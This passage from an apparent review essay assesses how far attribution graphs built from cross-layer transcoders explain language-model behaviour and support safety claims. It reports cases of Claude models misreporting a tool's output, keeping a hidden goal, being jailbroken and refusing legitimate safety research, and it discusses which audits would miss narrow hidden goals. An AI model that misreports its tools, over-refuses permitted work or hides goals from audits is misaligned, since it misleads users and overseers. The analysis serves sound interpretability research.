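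The researchers suspect, plausibly, that the features play the expected roles but capture the mechanism incompletely. For example, in a graph for the invented acronym "NDAG", the group that promotes an A in the second position contained only one feature, while a similar group for D contained six. Reversing the sign of the single feature hardly changed the output, but setting it to minus five times its value did. If the model spreads a step over several features and the CLT has found only some of them, changing those more strongly could make up for the ones it missed.

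The same push could also produce the expected output only because it drives the model into a state it never normally reaches. This is a serious concern because, in Che and Li's experiments on Gemma, a feature with a large effect under strong steering had almost none at its natural values. Strong steering shows what a feature can do to the output, but to learn what it normally does, researchers need to copy its value from a natural prompt or compare several steering strengths.

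When researchers have to steer a feature strongly, a control helps test whether the size of the disturbance alone explains the effect. In the jailbreak study, strongly steering a "make a bomb" feature usually produced a refusal, but steering a general "bomb" feature far more strongly rarely did, so size alone can't explain the difference.

Researchers also typically tried several layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect. This makes effects look bigger than they would at a range fixed in advance. There is a legitimate reason to search, because a range that is too long holds fixed the layers whose response matters. In the acronym graph, the features for "Analytics" act mostly through features in layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of the "Analytics" features to level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the range extended further.

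A prediction like that is a better test than the largest effect alone. Researchers could also choose the range on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another. Searching for the largest effect is less of a problem when the result is negative, because a feature that has no effect even at its best layer probably has little influence under that kind of intervention.

### Are cross-layer transcoders rewarded for shortcuts?

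The doubts so far apply to transcoders in general. An objection specific to CLTs is that their training favors leaving out intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a tiny network whose weights the researchers set by hand, so they knew its true mechanism.

The network takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

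XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$

$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ equals 1. If they are the same, both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer then combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

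With $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$ and $d = -1$, both $e$ and $g$ are 1, so $i$ is 1. If $b$ changes to 1, $e$ becomes 0 and so does $i$. The network therefore first computes the two XOR results from the inputs, then computes the answer from those results.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features recognized combinations of the four inputs and wrote the outputs of both layers directly. A graph from this CLT would show the inputs leading in a single step to the XOR results and, separately, to the final answer, with no connection between the XOR results and the answer. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network recovered the true second step.

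If someone sets $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ to zero before the second layer, the real network can no longer produce a positive answer, but according to the CLT's graph, the answer should not change.

An ordinary intervention on the CLT's features could easily miss this. Suppressing the feature that recognizes the combination above removes the XOR results, so the real second layer no longer gives a positive answer. This appears to confirm the graph's direct path, even though the real effect passes through a step that the graph omits. To detect the omission, researchers have to block the first layer's output from reaching the second.

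#### Why the shortcut is cheap

The sparsity penalty depends on the combined length of all the vectors that a feature writes. If feature $i$ writes a vector $\mathbf{w}_i^{\ell}$ to each layer $\ell$, that length is

$$\|\mathbf{W}_{dec,i}\| = \sqrt{\sum_{\ell} \|\mathbf{w}_i^{\ell}\|^2}$$

A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of 2. Four separate features, each writing a vector of length 1 to one layer, have lengths that sum to 4. The tanh function in the penalty widens the gap. With $c$ and all activations equal to 1, and leaving out the overall coefficient $\lambda$, the penalty is $\tanh(2) \approx 0.96$ for the single feature and $4\tanh(1) \approx 3.05$ for the four separate features.

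Once an early feature is active, it can therefore replace computation in later layers with little added penalty. In a CLT that only limits the number of active features, the extra outputs don't count toward the limit. One proposed remedy is to penalize the length of each output vector separately, so that writing to four layers adds about the same penalty as using four features. Another is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would also reduce the compute needed for training.

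For a function with only 16 inputs, a shortcut that is right for all of them may be good enough for predicting answers. But no transcoder can train on every input to a language model, so a table of shortcuts learned from common text may fail on a request that combines familiar ideas in a new way.

#### Evidence from language models

The researchers then looked for signs of the same problem in GPT-2, training CLTs and per-layer transcoders in closely matched ways. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In CLT graphs of Gemma 2 2B, features in the first two layers made nearly all of the contribution to the output, while in per-layer graphs the contribution was spread fairly evenly across layers.

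They also compared graphs of Gemma predicting "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software license, which it had memorized. In the per-layer graph, features for lists of present-tense verbs combined with features for forms of the word "sell". The CLT graph had no equivalent of the verb features and suggested that the model simply looked up the memorized word.

The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of verbs and on none of 20 controls, so they were not specific to the license. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a license the researchers made up. Gemma therefore seems to use some general grammar even for the license, and a reader of the CLT graph would not have known this.

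This example is only suggestive, because nobody knows the true mechanism in Gemma. The two kinds of transcoder also came from different projects, so the CLT may have missed the verb features for some reason other than training that rewards shortcuts.

A newer result for a larger model also suggests a milder bias than the one in GPT-2. Zhuo and colleagues used a CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base with an average of ten active features per layer, which could be distributed unevenly among the 36 layers. The third layer had 13.8, more than its low reconstruction error seems to require, and the last had only 0.9. Both numbers are consistent with early features doing some of the later layers' computation. But layer 16, where the model's activity is hard to reconstruct, had the most, 14.4. A CLT trained with JumpReLU, the function Anthropic uses, peaked at the same layer. The Qwen CLTs had not moved most of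 their computation to the first layers, although they could still have left out particular steps.

#### What cross-layer features offer in return

Letting a feature write to many layers shortens the paths in a graph. The residual stream vector tends to grow from layer to layer, so a model has to keep repeating a piece of information to stop newer information from drowning it out. Cross-layer features collapse this repetition, which cut the average path from 3.7 steps to 2.3 in the capital-city example. They also reduce the risk that one missing feature breaks a long chain.

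Ameisen and colleagues recognized this drawback from the start. In the same example, the per-layer graph shows features for Copenhagen activating a feature for Denmark, after which the two groups reinforce each other. The CLT graph omits this interaction. If the interaction also occurs in the original model, the CLT is unfaithful to that model.

Per-layer transcoders are not clearly more faithful overall, though. When the researchers disturbed the 18-layer model, both kinds of transcoder predicted the direction of the response about equally well. The per-layer version had a lower squared error after one layer, but its errors grew slightly faster over several. So we can't assume the per-layer graph is right when the two disagree. A sensible check is to build both graphs and, where they disagree, test the disputed step in the original model.

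### Replications on mechanisms that researchers already knew

Researchers can also test the method on behavior whose mechanism earlier work has partly explained. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this for GPT-2's completion of "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". In 2023, Michael Hanna and two colleagues found MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

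Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features, made a graph for the 1711 prompt, and selected the features with the strongest direct effects on the ten most likely outputs. It then varied the starting year over about 100 prompts and recorded which years each feature promoted. With the CLT, Goodfire found relevant features, including several that promote larger numbers, without the laborious experiments of the earlier study.

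In detail, however, the features looked different from the neurons. One of the most influential features promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and a third only when it was 11. Another feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, and an influential one promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

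The CLT recovered the general behavior but split it into narrower rules than the earlier study had found. Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt, and choosing them based on many starting years might have given a cleaner picture. The sparsity penalty may also have produced the narrow rules, as Lindsey and colleagues suggest in their joint review. That would fit Olah's toy model, in which the penalty favored a feature for one particular input.

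Addition is a harder case because researchers disagree about the mechanism. The joint review cites evidence that language models arrange numbers in a helix and add them by something like rotation. Attribution graphs instead show features that work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that transcoders can "shatter" a smooth geometric structure into many separate features.

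Some lookup features may nevertheless be real. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a feature can't go directly from two separate numbers to their sum. Suppose its input from the numbers $x$ and $y$ is $p(x) + q(y)$. Then

$$[p(1)+q(4)] + [p(2)+q(3)] = [p(1)+q(3)] + [p(2)+q(4)]$$

If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which have different sums, so the model needs an intermediate step. The same constraint applies to the model's own neurons. The researchers also found that the graphs broadly agree with an earlier study of neurons, which described addition as a set of approximate rules. The graph and the helix may describe the same computation at different levels, but someone who saw only the graph could miss the simpler pattern.

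### Which safety claims hold up?

The best-supported claims are about how a group of features affects the original model's behavior. In the Haiku variant with a hidden goal, suppressing the bias features reduced behaviors that the model had never been trained to show. In the bleach and ammonia example, suppressing the "harmful request" features removed the refusal but not the warning about danger. Both results can hold even if the CLT doesn't divide the computation exactly as the model does.

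Claims about intermediate steps are also fairly strong if an intervention supports them, because CLTs are known to be biased toward leaving such steps out. A CLT with that bias is unlikely to add a false "Texas" step between Dallas and Austin, and swapping in California changed the answer as expected. The graphs are less reliable evidence that a model took a direct route or used a memorized answer. The direct path from Dallas to Austin might be real, but it could also be a longer path that the CLT compressed.

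The same doubt applies to anything researchers infer from a step missing from a graph. When Haiku guessed a cosine, the graph showed no sign of a calculation, and the jailbreak graph showed no feature for the hidden word. Haiku's spelling mistakes are some independent evidence that the second step really was missing. Without such evidence, researchers can conclude only that this CLT did not reveal the step.

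Claims about the relative importance of two paths are weaker still. In the chocolate example, the graph showed only a weak link from the bias features to the answer, yet suppressing those features changed the answer. Either they mattered more than the graph indicated, or the intervention was strong enough to exaggerate their role. A developer deciding which of two causes to fix would need to change each by a realistic amount and compare the results.

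A graph also cannot support the claim that a model has no hidden goal, or that a defense will work against every jailbreak. Both claims depend on steps the CLT may have left out and on inputs unlike the text the CLT was trained on. A developer relying on a mechanism across many situations has to test it in those situations, as Chen and Lindsey did when they used a graph to predict that Haiku would refuse a harmless question about detecting a bomb.

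## How much depends on what the researchers chose and labelled by hand?

A program can build and prune an attribution graph, but people decide which prompt to study, which output token to explain, what each feature means, which features belong together and which paths to draw. Different choices could produce a different diagram of the same model. Researchers may therefore find a tidy mechanism because they picked prompts where one appeared and gave the features names that fitted it.

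### Choosing the prompt and the token

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and all their case studies come from those successes. The figure is rough and subjective, and it covers whatever prompts the team happened to try, so we can't use it to estimate how often the method would explain a refusal or a hallucination. Ameisen and colleagues built graphs for 260 short passages of ordinary text, but they used them to compute scores such as completeness, which don't measure whether a person could explain the graph.

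This selection weakens some claims more than others. One good example is enough to show that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but not how it usually refuses, because the method may work best on prompts that the model handles in an unusually simple way. The wording of a prompt can also matter. Changing one word of the jailbreak made Haiku much more likely to refuse.

Researchers must then pick an output token. They traced Haiku's refusals back from "I", which shows why Haiku began to apologize but not why it gave a particular reason later in the response. Arora and colleagues make this choice less important by tracing back from the five most likely next tokens together, though researchers still have to choose where in the response to look. Researchers also set by hand the pruning threshold that determines which nodes a reader sees.

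### Naming the features

Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated labels, but they generally found human labels more reliable. Features that respond to a specific word or promote a specific token are the easiest to label, while more abstract features, which are common in middle layers, take more work.

Two-digit addition is a rare case in which researchers can check their labels. There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, so Ameisen and colleagues could plot how each feature responds to all of them. They found numerous mistakes in the labels they had given the same features based on ordinary text. For example, they had thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. A feature for sums ending in 5 would also respond to 7 + 8, so the two kinds of feature belong to different steps of the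 calculation.

The researchers also struggled to tell whether a feature responded to only a few inputs or whether those inputs were just common in the text they had looked at.

Nobody can list every possible harmful request in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues expect labelling to be much worse for "dozens of gradations of refusal features", and suspect that labels such as "harmful request" lump together features with different roles. An intervention may not reveal this mistake. If suppressing a group of features stops the model from refusing, the group might represent harm, an intention to refuse, or something else that usually accompanies both.

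### Why researchers group features

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during". If the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) had a general feature for saying "during", it would be active on all twelve, but each feature was active on only some of them. The features became less general as the CLT got larger.

In feature splitting, a transcoder divides a concept into narrower features than a person needs. In a related problem, feature absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one in some cases, so a general feature for US cities might respond to all of them except New York and Los Angeles.

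Grouping narrow features restores the general concept but hides the differences between them. It also makes prompts harder to compare. Two diagrams could each contain a "say during" supernode without sharing a single feature, so the shared name doesn't establish a shared mechanism. Researchers could also miss a shared mechanism, because two prompts may use it through different features. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues regard the amount of generalization they found as a lower bound.

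The researchers had no fixed rule for grouping features into a supernode. In the graph for the invented name "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers merged them because only the word's first letter matters for an acronym and all three connect to the same later features. In other graphs, they grouped features that were active on similar text or promoted similar tokens. They chose whichever similarity mattered for the claim they were making, which creates a risk of circular reasoning.

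They also put a feature in the "Michael Jordan" group that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name. The grouping is reasonable for a prompt about Jordan, but the label describes the feature's role on that prompt better than it describes what the feature responds to in general. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically by their output directions or their connections, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They did not measure how coherent their own groups were and left readers to judge.

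### Drawing the diagram

The choice of groups also affects the arrows. For a source group $S$ and a target group $T$, Ameisen and colleagues calculate the strength of the arrow as

$$A_{S \to T} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} f_t \sum_{s \in S} A'_{t,s}}{\sum_{t \in T} f_t}$$

Here $A'_{t,s}$ is the normalized strength of the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$, and $f_t$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from outside its own group. Suppose the target group has one feature, which gets all its input from outside the group and has an edge of 0.6 from the source, so the arrow's strength is 0.6. If a researcher adds a second feature to the group that also gets all its input from outside but has no edge from the source, the strength falls to 0.3, although nothing in the model has changed.

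Researchers leave out the paths in an attribution graph that they consider uninteresting. Lindsey and colleagues call the resulting graphs "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications", and nobody has measured how much of Haiku's computation these graphs explain.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, scored a public, hand-made diagram of how Gemma 2 2B, an open model, answers the Dallas question. The diagram has 21 features in five groups, a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. The replacement score means that only 30% of the influence from the prompt to the output ran entirely through the features that someone had chosen to show, even though this is one of the best-understood examples.

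### How far the researchers limited their own freedom

Lindsey and colleagues' main safeguard was to settle their labels and groups before running the interventions, so they could not rename a group to suit the result. They also tried to choose their case studies before running validation experiments, which makes it less likely that they published only the cases that passed. They reported some failures, such as when the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan. They had more freedom in the interventions, where they adjusted the strength and the range of layers.

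They also published the interactive graphs behind their diagrams, so readers can check a feature's label against the text that activates the feature. However, these graphs are also simplified, and outsiders cannot test alternative explanations on Haiku.

Lindsey and colleagues present the cases as existence proofs, which is a fair defense of claims about what Haiku can do. Showing what it usually does requires evidence from many prompts, such as the 200 harmful requests in the refusal study.

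According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting validation. At that rate, reading the graphs for all 200 harmful requests by hand would take 200 to 400 hours. But it would be practical for several people to label and group the same graph separately. Comparing their results would show how much a diagram depends on who drew it.

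### Did the graphs produce real surprises?

Lindsey and colleagues say their case studies revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed. If so, this gives some protection against wishful labelling, because people are less likely to read a mechanism into a graph when they expect a different one. But the researchers did not preregister their hypotheses (record them before seeing the results) or run a blinded comparison. They describe their answer as subjective.

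The rabbit couplet supports the researchers' case best, because they expected Haiku to improvise and found that it planned instead. They were also surprised that the bias features in the model with a hidden goal were active in every conversation, and this result did not depend on how they drew their diagrams.

Other case studies were less surprising. Ferrando and colleagues had already found features for familiar and unfamiliar names, and Lindsey and colleagues had a clear idea of what to expect in the cosine example.

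Surprise is also hard to judge afterwards, because people may misremember what they expected. Chen and Lindsey avoided this problem in their work on the failed jailbreak by using the graph to make a prediction before testing it. For every graph, researchers could first write down the mechanism they expect, then report how often the graph showed a different one and how often interventions supported the graph.

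Lindsey and colleagues also argue that graphs are most useful for coming up with a hypothesis. Once researchers have one, they may be able to test it with something simpler, such as a probe. On this view, a few wrong labels do limited harm as long as someone tests the hypothesis properly.

### Letting a language model label and group

Automation could remove some of the labor and make the choices consistent. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* uses GPT-5 mini to group the features in a graph based on short descriptions of them. The model first groups the 50 most influential features, then assigns the rest in batches, then merges or drops groups. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a larger one.

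The researchers compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to that group. In the other, the model had to pick the five passages out of ten that activated features in the group.

| How the features were grouped | Picked the right feature | Picked the right passages |
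|---|---|---|
| By people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| By GPT-5 mini, using the top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| By GPT-5 mini, using all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| At random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Chance | 10% | 50% |

The first test probably favors GPT-5 mini. It gives higher scores to groups of features with similar descriptions, and GPT-5 mini formed its groups from such descriptions. People can also use the connections between features, which the test doesn't measure.

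A high score also doesn't mean the groups explain anything. When the researchers applied the method to about 200 addition problems, only 12 of the 1,885 groups had names that described a step of the arithmetic. Most named digits or symbols in the prompt. Yet in a sample of 20 of the graphs for these problems, the language model picked the right feature 87% of the time. The groups were coherent, but they did not capture the mechanism that earlier work had found.

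The method did better on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, finding a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. GPT-5 mini had access to the question and Gemma's most likely answers, which may have hinted at what to look for. But suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely and boosting them made it more likely, which is better evidence that they matter.

Automation also moves some of the human judgement into the instructions. GPT-5 mini is instructed to almost always leave features for grammar and sentence structure out of the groups. This makes sense for questions about capitals, but in the Haiku jailbreak the same rule would probably have excluded the "new sentence" features that helped determine when the model could refuse.

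#### Searching for interesting graphs

The same researchers tried to automate the choice of prompts. They annotated graphs for 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each one was, and read the top 10 themselves. Two seemed worth reporting. In one, Gemma completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the passage had not mentioned water. When the model continued, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River".

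This yield isn't comparable to the one-quarter success rate for Haiku, since the rating system may have rejected many useful graphs. The system also looked for types of structure already familiar from the Haiku study, such as hidden intermediate steps and competing answers. A search for unknown safety problems would need to find mechanisms that nobody had thought to look for.

#### Grouping by what the units do

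Arora and colleagues group neurons by their effects instead of by descriptions. For each neuron, they measure how much each word of the prompt contributes to its activity and how much the neuron contributes to each likely output. If two neurons have an input similarity of $a$ and an output similarity of $b$, their combined similarity on that prompt is

$$\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

The result is low if either number is low. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, it is 0.18, while a simple average would be 0.5. The formula therefore tends to separate neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in different directions.

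To test the descriptions, the researchers asked an expert and a language model to describe eight hand-made groups from the Texas example. They measured how well another language model could predict each group's behavior from the description. For inputs, the average correlation was 0.78 for the expert and 0.77 for the language model. For outputs, the averages were 0.65 for the expert and 0.81 for the language model. The language model had an advantage because the researchers kept the best-scoring of its 20 attempts.

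The researchers still chose the number of groups by hand, using 64 for state capitals and 20 for the medical jailbreak. Some of the automatic labels for the jailbreak did not fit the results.

#### Testing groups with swaps

Birardi and Paulo run each feature on four or five related prompts and use fixed rules to decide whether it represents a word, a broader concept, a relationship or an upcoming output. They then test the resulting groups by trying to swap one answer for another in Gemma 2 2B, much as Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas for California. They compare their groups with the same number of random features from the same layers, and with the graph's most influential features.

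| Subject | Swaps with labelled groups | With random features | With the most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

For each swap, the researchers tried several combinations of groups and steering strengths and counted the best result. This inflates the success rates, but they also searched for the best result with random features, so the search alone can't explain the large differences. The labels evidently capture something the model uses, at least for these simple factual questions.

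The automatic groups also did about as well as hand-made ones. They succeeded on 40 of 49 swaps to Texas, while the hand-made groups succeeded on 38 and random features on none. This is only a partial comparison with human work, because people had annotated only the Dallas graph, and the groups for the other 49 states came from the automatic method in both cases.

### Finding stories in random networks

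Random features inside a trained model are a useful control, but they don't show whether the same method would produce convincing labels for a network that had learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should routinely test interpretability methods on randomized networks. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study that showed a dead salmon photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, and the paper argues that interpretability has the same problem. In its own example, a probe could use the activity of a language model with random weights to predict whether film reviews were positive.

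Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran this kind of test on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model then described a sample of features from each autoencoder and used the descriptions to try to identify which tokens activated them. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model but differed more clearly for small models.

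Features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, even in late layers, while those from trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers. This makes sense because a random network still gives the same word the same starting vector each time and passes some of that information to later layers. A feature for the word "Dallas" is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about Dallas. A "Texas" feature that is active when the prompt mentions Dallas but not Texas is stronger evidence.

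Heap and colleagues' result casts more doubt on labels than on interventions, and they did not test transcoders or attribution graphs. A network with random weights wouldn't answer "Austin", so it couldn't reproduce the switch to "Sacramento". But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that causal experiments can mislead too. A network may have several pathways that are each enough to produce the same behavior, and exhaustive studies of toy models have found many incompatible explanations for one behavior. A successful intervention can therefore support one explanation without ruling out the others.

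The paper also suggests milder controls, such as randomizing only some layers or using a partly trained version of the model. These would suit attribution graphs better than a fully random network, because the model might still produce sensible text. Researchers could mix graphs from these controls with graphs from the real model and ask trained readers to explain each one without knowing its source. If the readers found equally convincing refusal circuits in both sets, the labels and diagrams alone would be poor evidence of how the real model refuses.

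## Have attribution graphs changed any safety decision?

When Lindsey and colleagues published their graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, they thought an audit that found no problem would justify only a "very modest update" towards believing a model is safe. Anthropic has since used attribution graphs while testing a much more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, and its published documents partly show what the graphs contributed.

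A graph can affect safety work at four levels:

- **Explanation:** it helps researchers understand something a model has already done.
- **Training change:** it leads the developer to correct the training data or retrain the model.
- **Risk evidence:** the developer cites it in an argument about how dangerous the model is.
- **Deployment decision:** it leads the developer to release, delay or restrict the model, or to add a safeguard.

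Training changes and deployment decisions count as safety decisions, but an explanation of a model's behavior does not, even if it leads to one. Evidence about risk is harder to judge, because a developer can cite a finding that didn't affect its decision. We would need to know whether the developer would have acted differently without the finding, and developers rarely publish that.

### What a clean result is worth

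A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. A developer who wants to include attribution graphs in one needs to know how often they miss a real problem. Suppose the developer thinks there is a probability $p$ that a model has a dangerous goal, and an audit would miss such a goal with probability $m$. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability after a clean result is

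$$P(\text{dangerous goal} \mid \text{clean result}) = \frac{p\,m}{p\,m + (1 - p)}$$

If a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous goal, an audit that misses 80% of such goals and finds nothing lowers that chance to about 8%. An audit that misses only 25% of them and finds nothing lowers it to about 3%. These figures are only illustrations, because no one has published a miss rate for attribution graphs. The published blind audits could have supplied one, but they used other tools.

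If a graph reveals a harmful path and an intervention confirms it, the developer has a specific problem to fix, even if the method misses many others. So we should expect graphs to be more useful for investigating a known problem than for showing that a model has none. Anthropic used them to investigate a known problem in Opus 4.6.

### A result the tool did not return

Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) describes two cases in which researchers built an attribution graph. They used crosscoders, which are related to transcoders and have features that can span several layers, and followed Kamath and colleagues' method for tracing attention.

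In the first case, an automated audit found that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported the output of tools, which are programs the model can call. This typically happened when a tool returned something wrong or surprising. In one test, the tool returned 492 for a math problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model claimed that the tool had returned 491. Features related to bugs and deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether the model had meant to deceive the user.

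The graph suggested a more innocent explanation, that the model had already worked out the answer before it called the tool. An "ends in 91" feature became active while the model was reading the question, and the model attended back to the answer when writing its response. An "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output pushed the model towards 492, but the tool's output had less influence than the answer the model had already worked out.

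Anthropic concluded that the model had not inserted the number in order to deceive. The graph supports a narrower conclusion, because it shows where 491 came from but not why the model attributed it to the tool. An honest answer could have given both numbers and noted that they differed.

Other evidence was less reassuring. Features for deception and deliberate errors became active after the model wrote 491. The researchers also used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. Its description of the activity on the token after the number included an attempt to give a "subtly wrong answer". That description fits only loosely, because the model misreported what the tool had returned but gave the correct answer to the problem. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, its replies questioned whether the output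 was really 491.

According to Anthropic, the model inserted the number without intending to deceive, then recognized that its report was misleading. The order of events supports this, but the published account includes no intervention on the "ends in 91" feature, so the evidence is weaker than in the best Haiku case studies, which included such tests. It would also have helped to test whether the model accurately reports surprising tool results when it cannot work out the answer itself. If it does, its own earlier calculation probably caused the misleading report.

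The two explanations call for different responses. Deliberate deception of users should prompt a wider search for deception, while a model that relies too much on its own arithmetic may only need training to report disagreements. Anthropic does not report that the graph led to either response, so this case counts only as a use of graphs to explain behavior. The graph may have spared the company an unnecessary investigation, but public documents rarely record decisions not to act.

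### An answer the model could not stop giving

The second case concerns what Anthropic calls answer thrashing, in which a model switches back and forth between two answers. During training, Opus 4.6 had to find the area of a triangle and correctly reached

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}S = -12, \qquad \text{so} \qquad S = 24$$

It then repeatedly wrote 48, noticed the mistake, and wrote 48 again. At one point it suggested that a demon had possessed it. Its final answer was 48.

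Anthropic often saw this behavior on problems that had been labeled with the wrong answer in training. In this case, training had rewarded the model for answering 48. The researchers therefore suspected that the model had memorized 48 and that this memory conflicted with its reasoning.

An attribution graph for the "48" in Opus 4.6's answer traced it back to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was reading the problem. An activation oracle applied to a token in the problem also described 48 as the standard answer. As in Haiku's false cosine calculation, the final number came from somewhere other than the written steps, though here the steps contradicted the answer instead of supporting it.

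The two methods agree, and memorization is the obvious explanation when a model keeps giving an answer it has just shown to be wrong. But the analysis covers one transcript, and the researchers already knew that the recorded answer was wrong. A stronger test would have compared the model with a version saved before it trained on this problem. If the model had memorized the answer, the "say 48" feature should not have been active in the earlier version.

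The obvious remedy is to correct the recorded answer, and a developer could find the error without the graph by checking the math. Anthropic does not say that the graph led it to correct any training problems, so this case also counts only as an explanation of the model's behavior.

The card discusses the case in its assessment of model welfare because the transcripts contained apparent distress. A feature for panic and anxiety was active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes. That figure comes from a sparse autoencoder, so it isn't evidence about what attribution graphs can do. Anthropic did not see this kind of distress in ordinary pilot use and did not expect it to occur often outside training.

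### Work that other tools did

The Opus 4.6 card uses several interpretability methods, and readers could easily credit attribution graphs with results that came from the others. An attribution graph is the only one of these methods that is meant to trace the steps from the input to a particular output. The others show what a model represents, or what happens when researchers change it.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. One user wrote about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. A feature for Russia had become active on the word "next", early in the message. In five such transcripts, the activation oracle's descriptions mentioned the reply's language long before the model replied.

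This suggests that the model had guessed the user's native language, but it doesn't show that the guess caused the switch. Tracing a graph back from the first Russian word might have tested that, but Anthropic describes no such graph for these cases.

The researchers also applied the oracle to the newline after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the line from Haiku's rabbit couplet. The oracle predicted a punchline about a rabbit. Opus 4.6 may have represented a rhyme at the same point as Haiku, but the oracle is also a language model and might have inferred the rabbit from the carrot. The graph and interventions for Haiku are better evidence of planning, because they connect the representation of the rhyme to the words that followed.

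Features and oracles also helped explain why Opus 4.6 refused to assist with some legitimate safety research. The UK AI Security Institute had reported such refusals in earlier models. Anthropic tried to reduce them, and on its own test the refusal rate fell from around 60% to 14%. In one of the remaining refusals, features for harmful and deceptive behavior were active on the user's request, before the model began to answer. This suggests that the model did treat the request as harmful and had not invented an excuse. However, the effort to reduce refusals began with reports about the models' behavior, not with analysis of their internals.

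### From explanations to risk assessments

Anthropic's *Risk Report: February 2026* (2026) assesses the catastrophic risk from the company's models as a whole. Its case on sabotage by Opus 4.6 makes four main claims about the model, then discusses monitoring and security. Interpretability is one of seven topics under the claim that the model could not have undermined Anthropic's tests of its alignment. The others include the model's ability to carry out hidden tasks, its awareness of being tested, and audits of deliberately misaligned models.

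The interpretability work took several person-weeks and covered many methods. The parts of the system card that Anthropic points to for its key findings include the graph for the misreported tool result, but not the one for answer thrashing. The work Anthropic cited as risk evidence therefore included at least one attribution graph, but the passage doesn't discuss graphs separately or give them particular weight.

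Anthropic thought it likely that the investigation would have caught a harmful goal that was active in many kinds of situations, but did not think this likely for a goal that was active only in situations the researchers had not studied. The miss rate $m$ in the earlier formula is therefore much higher for a narrow goal than for a broad one, so a clean result is weaker evidence against a narrow goal.

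The Haiku variant trained to please reward models had a broad goal of this kind, so researchers had many chances to notice it. Researchers studying ordinary conversations would have no such chance with a goal that appeared only when, for example, a model had access to important computer systems.

Anthropic rated the overall risk of sabotage as very low but not negligible. The rating would probably have been the same without the attribution graph, because much of the argument rested on behavioral tests, early use inside the company, monitoring and the model's limited abilities. Anthropic does not say how it weighed each piece of evidence, so this is an outsider's judgment.

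Anthropic also released Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. The contents list of its *System Card: Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026) has no section on the model's internals, and the company ran a somewhat less extensive alignment assessment. It argued that most of its conclusions about Opus 4.6's alignment also applied to Sonnet 4.6, partly because the two models had similar training and showed similar traits. That argument is reasonable for broad patterns of behavior, but it would be a poor reason to reuse an attribution graph, which describes how one model handled one prompt.

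#### A more capable model

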